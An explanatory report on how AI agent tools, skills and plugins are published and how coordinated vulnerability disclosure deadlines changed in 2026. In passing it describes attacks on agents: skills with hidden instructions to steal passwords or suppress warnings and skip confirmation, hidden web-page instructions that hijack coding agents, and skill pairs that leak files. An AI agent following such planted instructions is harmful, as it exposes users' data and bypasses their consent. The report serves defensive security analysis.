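# Publication Norms for Executable AI Agent Components

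## What is an executable agent component, and what can go wrong when one is published?

An executable agent component is a published artifact that an AI agent can load and act on, such as a tool, a skill, a plugin or a complete agent program. People share these components much like other open-source software, through code repositories and registries (sites or services that list components for others to install). Anyone who downloads a component can run it, so one that finds weaknesses in websites can be used on websites the user doesn't own.

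Publication norms are the conventions, written or unwritten, that govern this kind of sharing. In AI research they "concern when, how, and where research is published", according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers. The debate over them predates today's agents. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed assessing the risks of some technical work before publication, at a time when AI researchers who withheld results mostly did so to protect intellectual property. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields that already had procedures and institutions for such decisions. Skills, a type of agent component, date from October 2025, and GWU OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay from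 a university open-source office, describes the conventions for publishing them as still forming.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is an AI model that decides for itself how to carry out a task. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an expense claim. The agent reads the receipts, fills in the amounts, and submits them, but if a hotel bill exceeds the limit, it stops to ask. Anthropic divides such an agent into four parts.

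The model does the reasoning. The harness, which some papers call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and a loop in which to act. In the expense example, the harness might include a rule that the agent must flag anything over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the model can use, and without them it could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs. It determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach, so the same agent has different access on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

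Most published components change the harness or the tools. The model usually comes from another company, and the environment belongs to whoever installs the component, so its author controls only part of the agent that will run it.

A tool, in the narrow sense, is one function that the model can call, such as one that fetches a web page. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to a Linux Foundation body. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol, and may also offer data and prompt templates. The MCP specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". It requires applications to get the user's consent before invoking a tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

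A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Researchers use the word more loosely. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) found six structurally different things under that name, including small trained add-ons to a model's weights, but the skills that people install from registries are folders. According to OpenAI's *Skills*, an MCP server provides live information and actions, and a skill sets out when to use them, in what order, and what the finished work should contain.

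A plugin packages several such pieces to be installed together. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can hold skills, MCP servers, definitions of helper agents, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* likewise treats the skill as the format for writing a workflow and the plugin as the unit for distributing it. Plugins have broad access. Anthropic warns in its plugin documentation, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you". According to Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, most developers still install plugins without reading any of the source code.

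A complete agent program includes the whole harness, with its own prompts and tools, but the user typically has to connect a model. Some are offensive agents, built to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, for authorized testing or for attack.

### Inside a skill

Suppose a university security group writes a skill that tests websites for weak login handling, such as accepting easily guessed passwords. The group wants small organizations to be able to check their own sites without hiring a specialist. The skill's layout would follow a public format that a few dozen agent products now support.

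Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description, followed by ordinary written instructions. Authors can add separate folders for scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates. In the university's skill, SKILL.md would list the checks in order and instruct the agent to confirm that the user has permission to test the site. The scripts would run the checks. A reference document would describe how logins should be handled, and a template would set the format of the final report.

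The agent loads all this in stages:

1. At startup it loads only the name and description of each installed skill. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a fragment of one).
2. When a user asks whether a login page is safe, the model compares the request with the descriptions. If the login-testing skill matches, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens.
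3. The agent opens reference documents and runs scripts only as the instructions call for them.

The user may never mention the skill. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can by default choose one because the task fits its description.

Claude treats scripts differently from the other files. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes how Claude runs a script and receives only its output, without reading the code. This saves tokens and gives repeatable results, but it also means that a user cannot count on the model to notice something wrong in the code.

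The scripts run with the agent's permissions, which are often the user's own, according to the software company Red Hat. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that installing a skill creates no new privilege but lets the skill direct an agent that may already have access to files, the network and passwords. What the skill can then do depends on where it runs. Skills that run through Anthropic's programming interface are in a sealed container with no network access, while those in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the computer. The login-testing skill has to reach a website, so it would be useless in the sealed container, and its users would run it somewhere less restricted.

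Authors can list "allowed tools" at the top of SKILL.md, and the specification defines these tools as "pre-approved to run". Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent, the list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. Red Hat, however, recommends the field as a way to limit what an agent can use. A user who relied on it for that would be wrong about what the skill can do.

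### Three ways the login-testing skill could cause harm

**The skill works as intended and serves an attacker.** Someone downloads it and uses it against a shop whose owner never agreed to a test. The instruction to check for permission is a sentence in a text file that anyone can delete. The skill is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), describes the same dilemma for security research as a whole. It argues that the research should go ahead because many small and medium-sized organizations lack the resources to test their systems, while attackers keep improving.

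The victims of this kind of misuse are third parties who installed nothing. Asking a human to approve each step does not protect them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) observes that approval steps help well-meaning operators avoid accidents, but an attacker can simply approve the attack. One example of such misuse involves CyberStrikeAI, an AI penetration-testing tool that figured in a campaign against targets in Japan. The security company TrendAI analyzed the campaign, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

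**The skill is secretly malicious.** Someone else could copy the university group's skill, add an instruction to send any passwords the agent encounters to an outsider, and publish the result under a nearly identical name. Or an intruder could take over the group's account and publish the same addition as an update; Red Hat warns that an upgrade can make a safe skill harmful. In this case, the person who installs the skill is among the victims. The harmful part may be in a script or in the written instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) draws this distinction and gives the example of a spreadsheet-summarizing skill with a malicious directive disguised as a validation step. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) lists seven types of malicious skill, including one that presents itself as a setup or workflow helper but quietly instructs the agent to suppress warnings and skip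 confirmation.

**The skill is written in good faith but has flaws.** The group might write a script that saves test passwords where other users of the same computer can read them. It might also misjudge how many login attempts a site allows and lock real customers out of their accounts. Red Hat treats such vulnerabilities separately from malicious skills and recommends standard secure development practices, such as code review, testing, and a process for fixing the flaws found.

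A skill's advice can also be flawed. If the reference document goes out of date, the skill will keep approving login pages that fall short of current practice. The GWU OSPO essay describes a similar problem with a research budget skill that keeps producing confidently worded, well-formatted documents from last year's rules. People install a skill partly because they lack the author's expertise, so they are poorly equipped to notice that its advice is outdated.

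Researchers who measure the problem have to decide which of these harms to count. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) defines a malicious skill by its observable behavior and excludes negligent vulnerabilities. The detection method in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) flags patterns such as access to credentials regardless of intent, so it could well flag the university's honest skill. The paper acknowledges that automated analysis cannot separate legitimate security tools from malicious ones.

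Pandey and colleagues score intent and reach separately for this reason. Of the 6,309 listings they examined, about one in twenty were rated malicious or suspicious, while seven in ten had at least one significant capability, such as running commands or reading files. Neither score would reveal the misuse of a benign skill, because the attacker's files are identical to the university's and only the user and the target differ.

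### What each kind of release hands over

The university group could instead have published a paper explaining how login handling goes wrong, but a reader who wanted to test a site would still have had to build something. An exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, works immediately, but only on systems that still have the flaw. An exploit's author can also warn the maker of the affected product and wait for a patch before publishing. Happe and colleagues argue that this is hardly possible for a general-purpose offensive agent, because there is no particular flaw to report. They compare building such an agent to teaching students how to test systems. The login-testing skill has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because weak login handling occurs on unrelated websites, and each owner would have to fix their own site.

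Publishing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, gives users a much broader ability, but they need sufficient hardware to run the model and a harness to turn it into an agent. By contrast, a skill or an agent program consists of text and code and has little ability of its own. It supplies a procedure for directing a model the user already has, or a stronger one that appears after publication.

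| What the author releases | What the reader receives | What the reader still needs | What can limit it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | An explanation | The ability to build a working version | Very little, since readers keep what they learned |
| Single exploit | Working code for a particular flaw | A system that still has the flaw | Patches |
| Model weights | A general ability to run and modify | Hardware and a harness | Very little once others hold copies |
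| Agent component | A working procedure for many targets | A model and somewhere to run it | Removal from registries, updates, and limits on hosted models |

The limits in the last row are partial. Installing a skill means copying a folder, so removing the listing stops new downloads from that registry but does not affect existing copies. It also does not affect forks, the separate versions that other people make from the original. Forks are a normal part of open-source work, and the GWU OSPO essay reports that a skill for reviewing scientific writing already has more than a hundred. Updates reach people who keep their components current, so they are a reasonable remedy for an unintentional flaw, but an attacker has no reason to install a safer version.

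The security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent forks remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

The model's provider, rather than the component's author, has one further point of control. A company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it and refuse some requests. Happe and colleagues note that autonomous penetration testing depended on hosted models until recently, but that research now indicates that small models, which people can run on their own machines, achieve competitive results. When people run a model themselves, no provider can refuse their requests.

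## How does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work, and what has AI done to its deadlines?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is security researchers' established procedure for deciding what to publish about a single software flaw, and when. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and publishes after a fix or a deadline, which has usually been 90 days. During 2026, AI models made flaws easier to find and patches quicker to exploit, and in November both Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines.

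### From a private report to the full details

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that would let a stranger take over a widely used web server. The case would normally run as follows:

1. The researcher confirms that the flaw is real and works out what an attacker could do with it. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each report before it goes out, even when an AI system found the flaw.
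2. The researcher privately tells the vendor (the company that makes the software) or, for an open-source project, its maintainers. The report describes the impact and lists the affected versions. It often includes a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates that an attacker could exploit the flaw.
3. An embargo begins. Both sides keep the flaw private while the vendor investigates, and the deadline runs from the day of the report.
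4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a patch. Open-source fixes often have further to travel. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, publish a fix, and then distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian, which package Linux for users, each have to ship it.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory telling users what to update. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
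6. The researcher publishes the full technical details, often after a further wait so that users can install the patch.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, put these steps on a fixed schedule from 2021 until November 2026. Its *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it. If the vendor patched the web server on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero would publish anyway, unless the vendor could finish within a 14-day grace period. When attackers were already exploiting a flaw, the vendor had only 7 days to patch it.

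### Who decides when the public finds out

Researchers argued about coordinated disclosure long before AI could find flaws. Under the rival practice, full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything immediately, even if no patch exists. The best argument for it is that an embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and nobody can be sure that they don't. Users need to know about a flaw to switch off the affected service or restrict access to it until a patch arrives, and a vendor that faces no publicity has little reason to hurry.

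The best argument for coordinated disclosure is that attackers can use the details of a vulnerability at once, while most users have to wait for the vendor to fix it. Publishing before the fix is ready therefore exposes people to attacks they might otherwise have escaped. On the strictest version of this view, the vendor should choose the publication date.

According to Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers tried letting vendors set the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. With a deadline, researchers still report the flaw privately, but the vendor can't postpone publication indefinitely. Project Zero at first used "coordinated" disclosure to mean that vendors set the timing, in contrast to its own deadlines, but companies now commonly use the term for policies that have deadlines.

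The length of the deadline was a judgment about how long users should go without information they could act on. Google (2010) set it at 60 days for critical flaws, while accepting that vendors could not fix everything in that time. Google changed it to 90 days in February 2015. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports that after Project Zero made a 90-day window automatic in January 2020, several other research teams followed, including Facebook's that September.

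Vendors mostly met the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 without a patch. One vendor's responses became 40 percent faster over seven years. These figures come from Project Zero itself, and they can't establish what the same vendors would have done without a deadline, but the results are a large improvement on waits of six months or more.

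Project Zero also argued that publishing the few unfixed flaws did little harm, because turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill that anyone capable of it could have found another flaw anyway. This argument was reasonable when exploits were hard to build, but it weakens as AI makes building them easier.

A 90-day embargo makes sense if attackers sometimes rediscover a flaw, which gives vendors a reason to hurry, but not so quickly that the embargo protects nobody. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, lists four assumptions behind the embargo: the finder is probably alone, anyone else who finds the flaw will also take their time, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into an exploit. Anand thinks all four are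 now false.

### Why researchers hold back exploit code after a patch

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it gives attackers a clue because they can compare the old code with the new. A proof of concept would save them much of the remaining work, so many researchers withhold it until users have had time to update. Willis (2021) introduced this wait at Project Zero, giving users an extra 30 days that they had not routinely had before. Attackers do watch for such details. ITPro reports that they began scanning for systems to attack soon after technical information about critical flaws in F5's BIG-IP, a networking product, was published.

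While a proof of concept is withheld, administrators can't use it to decide which patches are urgent, and security teams can't use it to check that a fix works or to recognize an attack. Project Zero notes that attackers have the incentive to analyze a patch in depth, while defenders rarely have the resources to. It also regarded a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if nothing in the patch mentions security. Withholding the proof of concept therefore helps only to the extent that attackers are slow to work out the vulnerability from the patch.

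### What changed in 2026

Experienced specialists used to need days to turn a software patch into a working exploit. With a language model's help, Anand did it in 30 minutes, using the published changes from several security patches for React, a widely used web framework. In *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) suggests assuming that attackers need no time for this step, and calls that a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of their behavior.

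A person who finds a flaw is also less likely to be the only one who has found it. In April, Anand told an online store about a flaw that let shoppers buy things without paying, and learned that ten other people had reported it to the store in the previous six weeks. Nobody knows how many others found the flaw without reporting it.

The number of reports has grown as well. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs that pay researchers for reports, paused its own in March because open-source maintainers could not keep up with the discoveries, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI tools expose decades of insecure code.

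Faster rediscovery and faster exploitation make it more dangerous to leave a flaw unfixed, which favors shorter deadlines. But a flood of reports slows each fix, because the same maintainers have to handle all of them, and shorter deadlines then mean publishing more flaws before they are fixed.

### Should maintainers drop embargoes?

On April 28, 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security (Stanley, 2026). Stanley worried that other people might find the same flaw with the same model. Maintainers were also using public AI services to write fixes and advisories, and Stanley worried that an AI company might train its models on those conversations and so reveal an embargoed flaw to other customers. Stanley was tempted to treat any flaw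 found with AI as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop bothering with embargoes.

Bachmeyer (2026) agreed in a reply to the list, arguing that maintainers should treat flaws that a model can find as already public, because criminals can use the model too. Tarreau (2026) had started to work this way, releasing fixes quickly with unnecessary details removed from their descriptions instead of observing an embargo. In Tarreau's view, an embargo leaves users exposed for as long as it lasts, and an attacker doesn't need an expensive model to find the flaw, since running a small one several times may be enough.

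Dahlman (2026) defended embargoes, noting that the Linux distributions' private list limits them to 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model on leaked conversations. Dahlman added that others can more easily rediscover a flaw found with a small model on a home computer than one a company spent tens of thousands of dollars to find. The main argument was that AI had sped up reporting more than fixing, so making every report public would not get patches written sooner and would interrupt maintainers with false emergencies.

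In a later message, however, Stanley explained that managing so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks, and that public reports would let more people help with the fixes. Both sides could therefore cite the shortage of maintainers' time, which Dahlman thought openness would waste and Stanley hoped it would relieve. Who is right probably depends on the project. A large project may have volunteers ready to write a patch, but a small one may have a single maintainer, and people would read its public reports without helping to fix the problems.

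Stanley had also heard from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. They argued that public models take about six months to absorb new data, and that with enough time and money someone can find any flaw, with or without AI. Stanley settled on the moderate position of avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary and taking care with public AI services during an embargo.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

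The day after Stanley's first message, the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw it had found with its own AI tooling. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it, and affected most distributions released since 2017. According to a notice from UCLA (2026), Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on March 23, and the kernel developers committed a fix on April 1. The fix had been public for four weeks when Theori published the flaw.

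The distributions nevertheless had no clear warning that this fix mattered more than others. Solar Designer (2026), who helps run the distributions' private list, looked for one in the kernel team's public records. The team had scored Copy Fail's severity at 7.8 out of 10 on April 25, but it scored 168 flaws that day, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. Solar Designer wanted a direct message sent to the distributions about a week before publication.

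The rules made it awkward to warn the distributions. Researchers had to notify the kernel team first and wait for its fix before contacting the distributions, and the two groups had different secrecy policies. In March, the security company Qualys announced that it would stop coordinating with both and deal only with the kernel team. Better coordination might have helped with Copy Fail, because the distributions had received no warning and more time would not have changed that. By May 1, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack.

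Dirty Frag, a pair of related Linux flaws, followed within days. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported them to the kernel maintainers on April 29 and 30 and submitted patches to a kernel development mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On May 7, Kim gave the distributions the details privately, under an embargo that was to end on May 12. That same day, someone else published an exploit for one of the flaws. With the distributions' agreement, Kim then released everything, although one flaw still had no patch in the kernel and the distributions had not yet shipped fixes.

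News reports described a broken embargo, which The Decoder attributed to people who had discovered the flaw independently. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) gives a different explanation for at least one of the exploits in circulation. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and built the exploit from the public fix, after another developer pointed out that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. James (2026) welcomed the correction and added that the case showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

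According to SiCk, the embargo began too late to be effective. It covered Kim's write-up and exploit, but a fix that revealed one of the flaws was already public. Embargoes on open-source software have always had this weakness, and a few days of private preparation were more useful when attackers took weeks to analyze a patch. Patching quickly also has risks. In an initial analysis that Solar Designer forwarded to the list on May 13, Kim concluded that one of the Dirty Frag patches had accidentally opened up another flaw.

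Early publication let administrators protect their systems before the patches arrived. Help Net Security advised them to block or unload the parts of the kernel that Dirty Frag affected, although this could disrupt work that relied on those parts. Supporters of full disclosure have this kind of precaution in mind. But attackers could read the same details, and by May 11 Microsoft was seeing a limited number of attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

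### The new deadlines

On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would publish flaws a fixed number of days after reporting them, whether or not the vendor had fixed them. The deadline is 90 days at first, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028. The team also dropped the grace period, because there were too many reports to negotiate over each one. A few exceptions remain, including flaws under active attack and rare hardware problems.

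The schedule was gradual because vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that companies might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or give up on a deadline they had no chance of meeting.

Project Zero has also dropped the separate 30-day wait after a patch, reasoning that attackers can read the patch anyway. The time users have to install a patch before the details are published now depends on when the vendor releases it. Under a 90-day deadline, a patch on day 10 gives users 80 days, more than the 30 they had before, but a patch on day 89 gives them one. Once the deadline falls to 30 days, users will have at most 30 days, and often much less.

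Anthropic went further than Google on deadlines but kept the wait. It announced the change three days after Google in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), explaining that fixes are no longer made at human speed and that it was seeing the same flaws rediscovered more often. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. From January 1, 2027, maintainers will have 30 days for new reports of critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all other new reports. Earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline.

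Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is 7 days, which may be extended by another 7. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full technical details. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack. It may also adjust the timing for flaws that are unusually hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure, and for weaknesses that many projects share and no single vendor can fix.

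| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for others | No fixed deadline |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without the vendor's consent |
| Wait after a patch | None | 30 days before full details | None specified |
| In force | Since November 13, 2026 | For reports from January 1, 2027 | Published September 2025 |

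Google and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. Anthropic gives maintainers more time for less serious flaws and usually accepts a maintainer's severity rating when it differs from its own. A maintainer who rates a flaw as medium rather than high thus gains 15 days. Anthropic's approach suits maintainers who must decide what to fix first, but it also gives them a reason to choose the lower rating.

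OpenAI takes an older approach. Under its policy, it does not "commit to strict publication timelines" and usually publishes only with the vendor's or maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. Maintainers therefore do not face an arbitrary deadline, but they and their users cannot predict when a flaw will become public.

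In June 2026, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). A team like this addresses Dahlman's objection more directly than a deadline can because it adds people who can handle the reports.

### Anthropic's dashboard and ledger

Anthropic publishes figures that show where reports pile up. It uses Claude models, including the restricted-access Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. Outside security firms check many of the results before maintainers see them. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gave these counts:

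| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and some of those may be false alarms. The confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws, partly because some reports had gone out only days earlier. AI has made flaws easier to find, but people still have to do much of the work that follows, and human review was limiting how many findings reached maintainers at all.

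The dashboard includes a ledger that lets outsiders check Anthropic's later claims without learning about a flaw too early. The ledger relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from documents. Changing even one character of a document changes its hash, and nobody can practically recover the text from the hash.

For each finding, Anthropic puts the project's name, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and other details into a file, and publishes only the file's hash and a date in a ledger. After reporting the flaw, it adds the status and severity. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the file. As Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, anyone can then compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic has not changed the file since it computed the original hash.

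The hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. An outsider can be sure only that the file existed by the time someone saw its hash in public. The ledger also doesn't warn the users of any particular product. Project Zero tried a more open method in 2025, announcing that it would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025).

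About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined it in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Garrity called the ledger a meaningful first step but found that it listed only 27 fixed flaws and gave no basis for its severity ratings. Ten findings had already passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 would reach it within a month. Garrity also found the policy contradictory, because in one passage Anthropic promised details as soon as a patch was out, and in another it promised to wait. The revised policy still contains both passages, with new numbers. They are compatible if Anthropic means to publish a brief notice first and the full details later, but it doesn't say so.

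At that point, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidates, and Garrity estimated that reporting the rest at the same pace would take about 2.4 years. In the meantime, other people with AI tools, possibly including attackers, would probably find many of the same flaws. By November, the number of unreported candidates had grown from about 21,400 to about 32,900. Many of those may be duplicates or mistakes, but a shorter deadline doesn't help with the real flaws, because the disclosure period begins only when a maintainer receives a report.

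Garrity was right to doubt the deadline. In its November announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had gone unpublished for more than 90 days. It gave the maintainers of the affected projects another 30 days, after which it would begin publishing the reports on January 1, 2027.

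## Which parts of vulnerability disclosure carry over to agent components?

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone who can fix the flaw, a fix that removes it, and a time after which publishing the details does little harm. All three usually exist for a flaw in a single agent component, but none exist for a general offensive agent. Other cases fall in between.

| Case | Whom to notify | What a fix would be | When publication becomes safe |
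|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one tool or skill | Its maintainer or the agent's maker | A corrected version | Once users have had time to update |
| Malicious skill in a registry | The registry | Removal, plus cleanup by people who installed it | Almost immediately |
| Risk from combining harmless skills | Registries, agent makers and model providers | Several partial changes | No clear date |
| Way around a model's refusals | The model provider | Stronger safeguards, which rarely block everything | Disputed |
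| General offensive agent | Nobody in particular | None | No date |

### A flaw in one tool or skill

Suppose a user finds that the university's login-testing skill stores test passwords insecurely. The user tells the group privately, the group fixes the script and releases a new version, and the details can be published after people have had time to install it. The group should also warn the owners of any forks, whose copies still contain the old script. Otherwise, the usual disclosure process and deadlines make sense.

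Who should receive a vulnerability report depends on where the flaw is. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in systems that Anthropic runs and excludes systems that third parties own. A report about a flaw in a third party's MCP server therefore goes to that server's author, while a report about a flaw in how an agent handles its tools goes to the agent's maker.

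Researchers and vendors may still disagree about what counts as a flaw. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, describes 15 security issues that its researchers reported to vendors. Two were duplicates, and vendors fixed two and gave them CVE numbers. Vendors declined to fix some of the other reported behavior because they considered it intended. Their security rules did not cover attacks that begin with something the user does, such as asking the agent to read a web page with hidden instructions. The researchers replied that searching the web and copying a code repository are normal uses of a coding agent. Their reply is strong because users could avoid such attacks only by giving up much of what the agent is for. When a vendor refuses to act, there is no patch to wait for, and continued secrecy only stops users from protecting themselves.

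Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a flaw may appear only some of the time. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty program that covers attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. A threshold like this gives the vendor something to test a fix against. But an attack that works one time in ten could still be worthwhile for someone who can try it on thousands of people.

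### A malicious skill in a registry

If the author of a skill made it harmful on purpose, a private report to the author would only warn the attacker. The report has to go to the registry, which can remove the listing. In effect it is a takedown request, and the outcome depends on the registry's rules. If an intruder has taken over an honest author's account, the reporter also needs to tell the author, using a channel other than that account.

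Most of the reasons for an embargo disappear when a skill is malicious, because the attacker already knows about the danger and the victims don't. People who have installed the skill need its name quickly so they can delete it and change any passwords it may have accessed. The registry might reasonably ask for a day or two to look for other listings by the same attacker. The person who reported the skill can leave the harmful code out of the announcement, because victims don't need it and imitators could reuse it.

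### Harmless skills that become risky together

An agent with two skills could leak a private document even if neither skill could do so alone. For example, a research assistant skill might be able to read files but have no internet access, while a second skill has internet access but can't read files. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such combinations occur among skills from ClawHub, a public registry.

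Researchers collected 1,520 agent skills and used a scanner to label what each could do, such as read files, use the network or handle passwords. They defined ten risky combinations of these abilities. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of the combinations. Those 651 skills form 211,575 possible pairs, and the scanner flagged 22 percent of those pairs as risky.

The scanner raises many false alarms. For example, it can flag a skill as handling keys because of the phrase "no API keys needed". Wang and colleagues drew a sample of 200 flags, had two AI models assess each one, and had a person check the results. After weighting, about 18 percent of the flags were judged correct. With a further assumption about how the flags overlap, they estimate that around 4 percent of all the pairs, or 8,600, carry a real risk. The estimate is rough because it relies on one reviewer, who saw the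 models' verdicts first. Even if it were four times too high, there would be about 2,000 risky pairs among a fraction of one registry's skills.

When two skills are unsafe only in combination, reporting them to their developers would achieve little, since each developer could correctly answer that their own skill was safe. In their disclosure statement, Wang and colleagues explain that the finding is structural, so "there is no one vendor patch to coordinate". They published overall figures, named only skills that were already public, and removed a detail that could have made the paper useful as an attack recipe.

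Several organizations could each reduce the risk. A registry could require skills to declare which files and network connections they need. An agent's maker could keep skills separate, or ask the user before information passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated one that uses the network. Wang and colleagues also propose comparing each new skill with those already present when it is installed, and their version of this check takes less than a millisecond.

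Model providers can also help by training models to refuse. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run an untrusted program, varying only the installed skills. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair of skills. The pair made the action possible for an agent but didn't make the models more willing to take it. Two other models made no attempt in 17 trials where the instruction came from a file. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a risky pair is less urgent than a flaw attackers can already use.

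The lack of a single responsible vendor is less of a problem for any one agent product than for the ecosystem as a whole. The study assumes that an agent gives all its skills shared access, and the agent's maker could change that for every user. A researcher could report the shared access to each maker as a design flaw. Judging by the replies in *Takedown*, some makers would probably say it is intended.

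Disclosure for Linux also involves many parties, but the distributions all wait for the same kernel fix. When a vulnerability comes from combining skills, the registry, the agent's maker and the model provider would each make a different change, and none of them could tell when the others had done enough to make the details safe to publish.

A central office could at least send the report to every affected company. Longpre and Appel (2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* because many researchers who find flaws in AI systems report them to only one of the affected companies, or to nobody. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies and agencies could subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about a Llama model.

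In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting form that can send one submission to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. They had first reviewed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Researchers had repeatedly asked them where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and the answer was often to fill in several of these forms. Anthropic's policy asks for a separate report to each affected company. A shared form would save a lot of work, but none of the 12 systems belonged to a skill registry, and organizations that receive the same report would still need to decide which of them should act.

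### A way around a model's refusals

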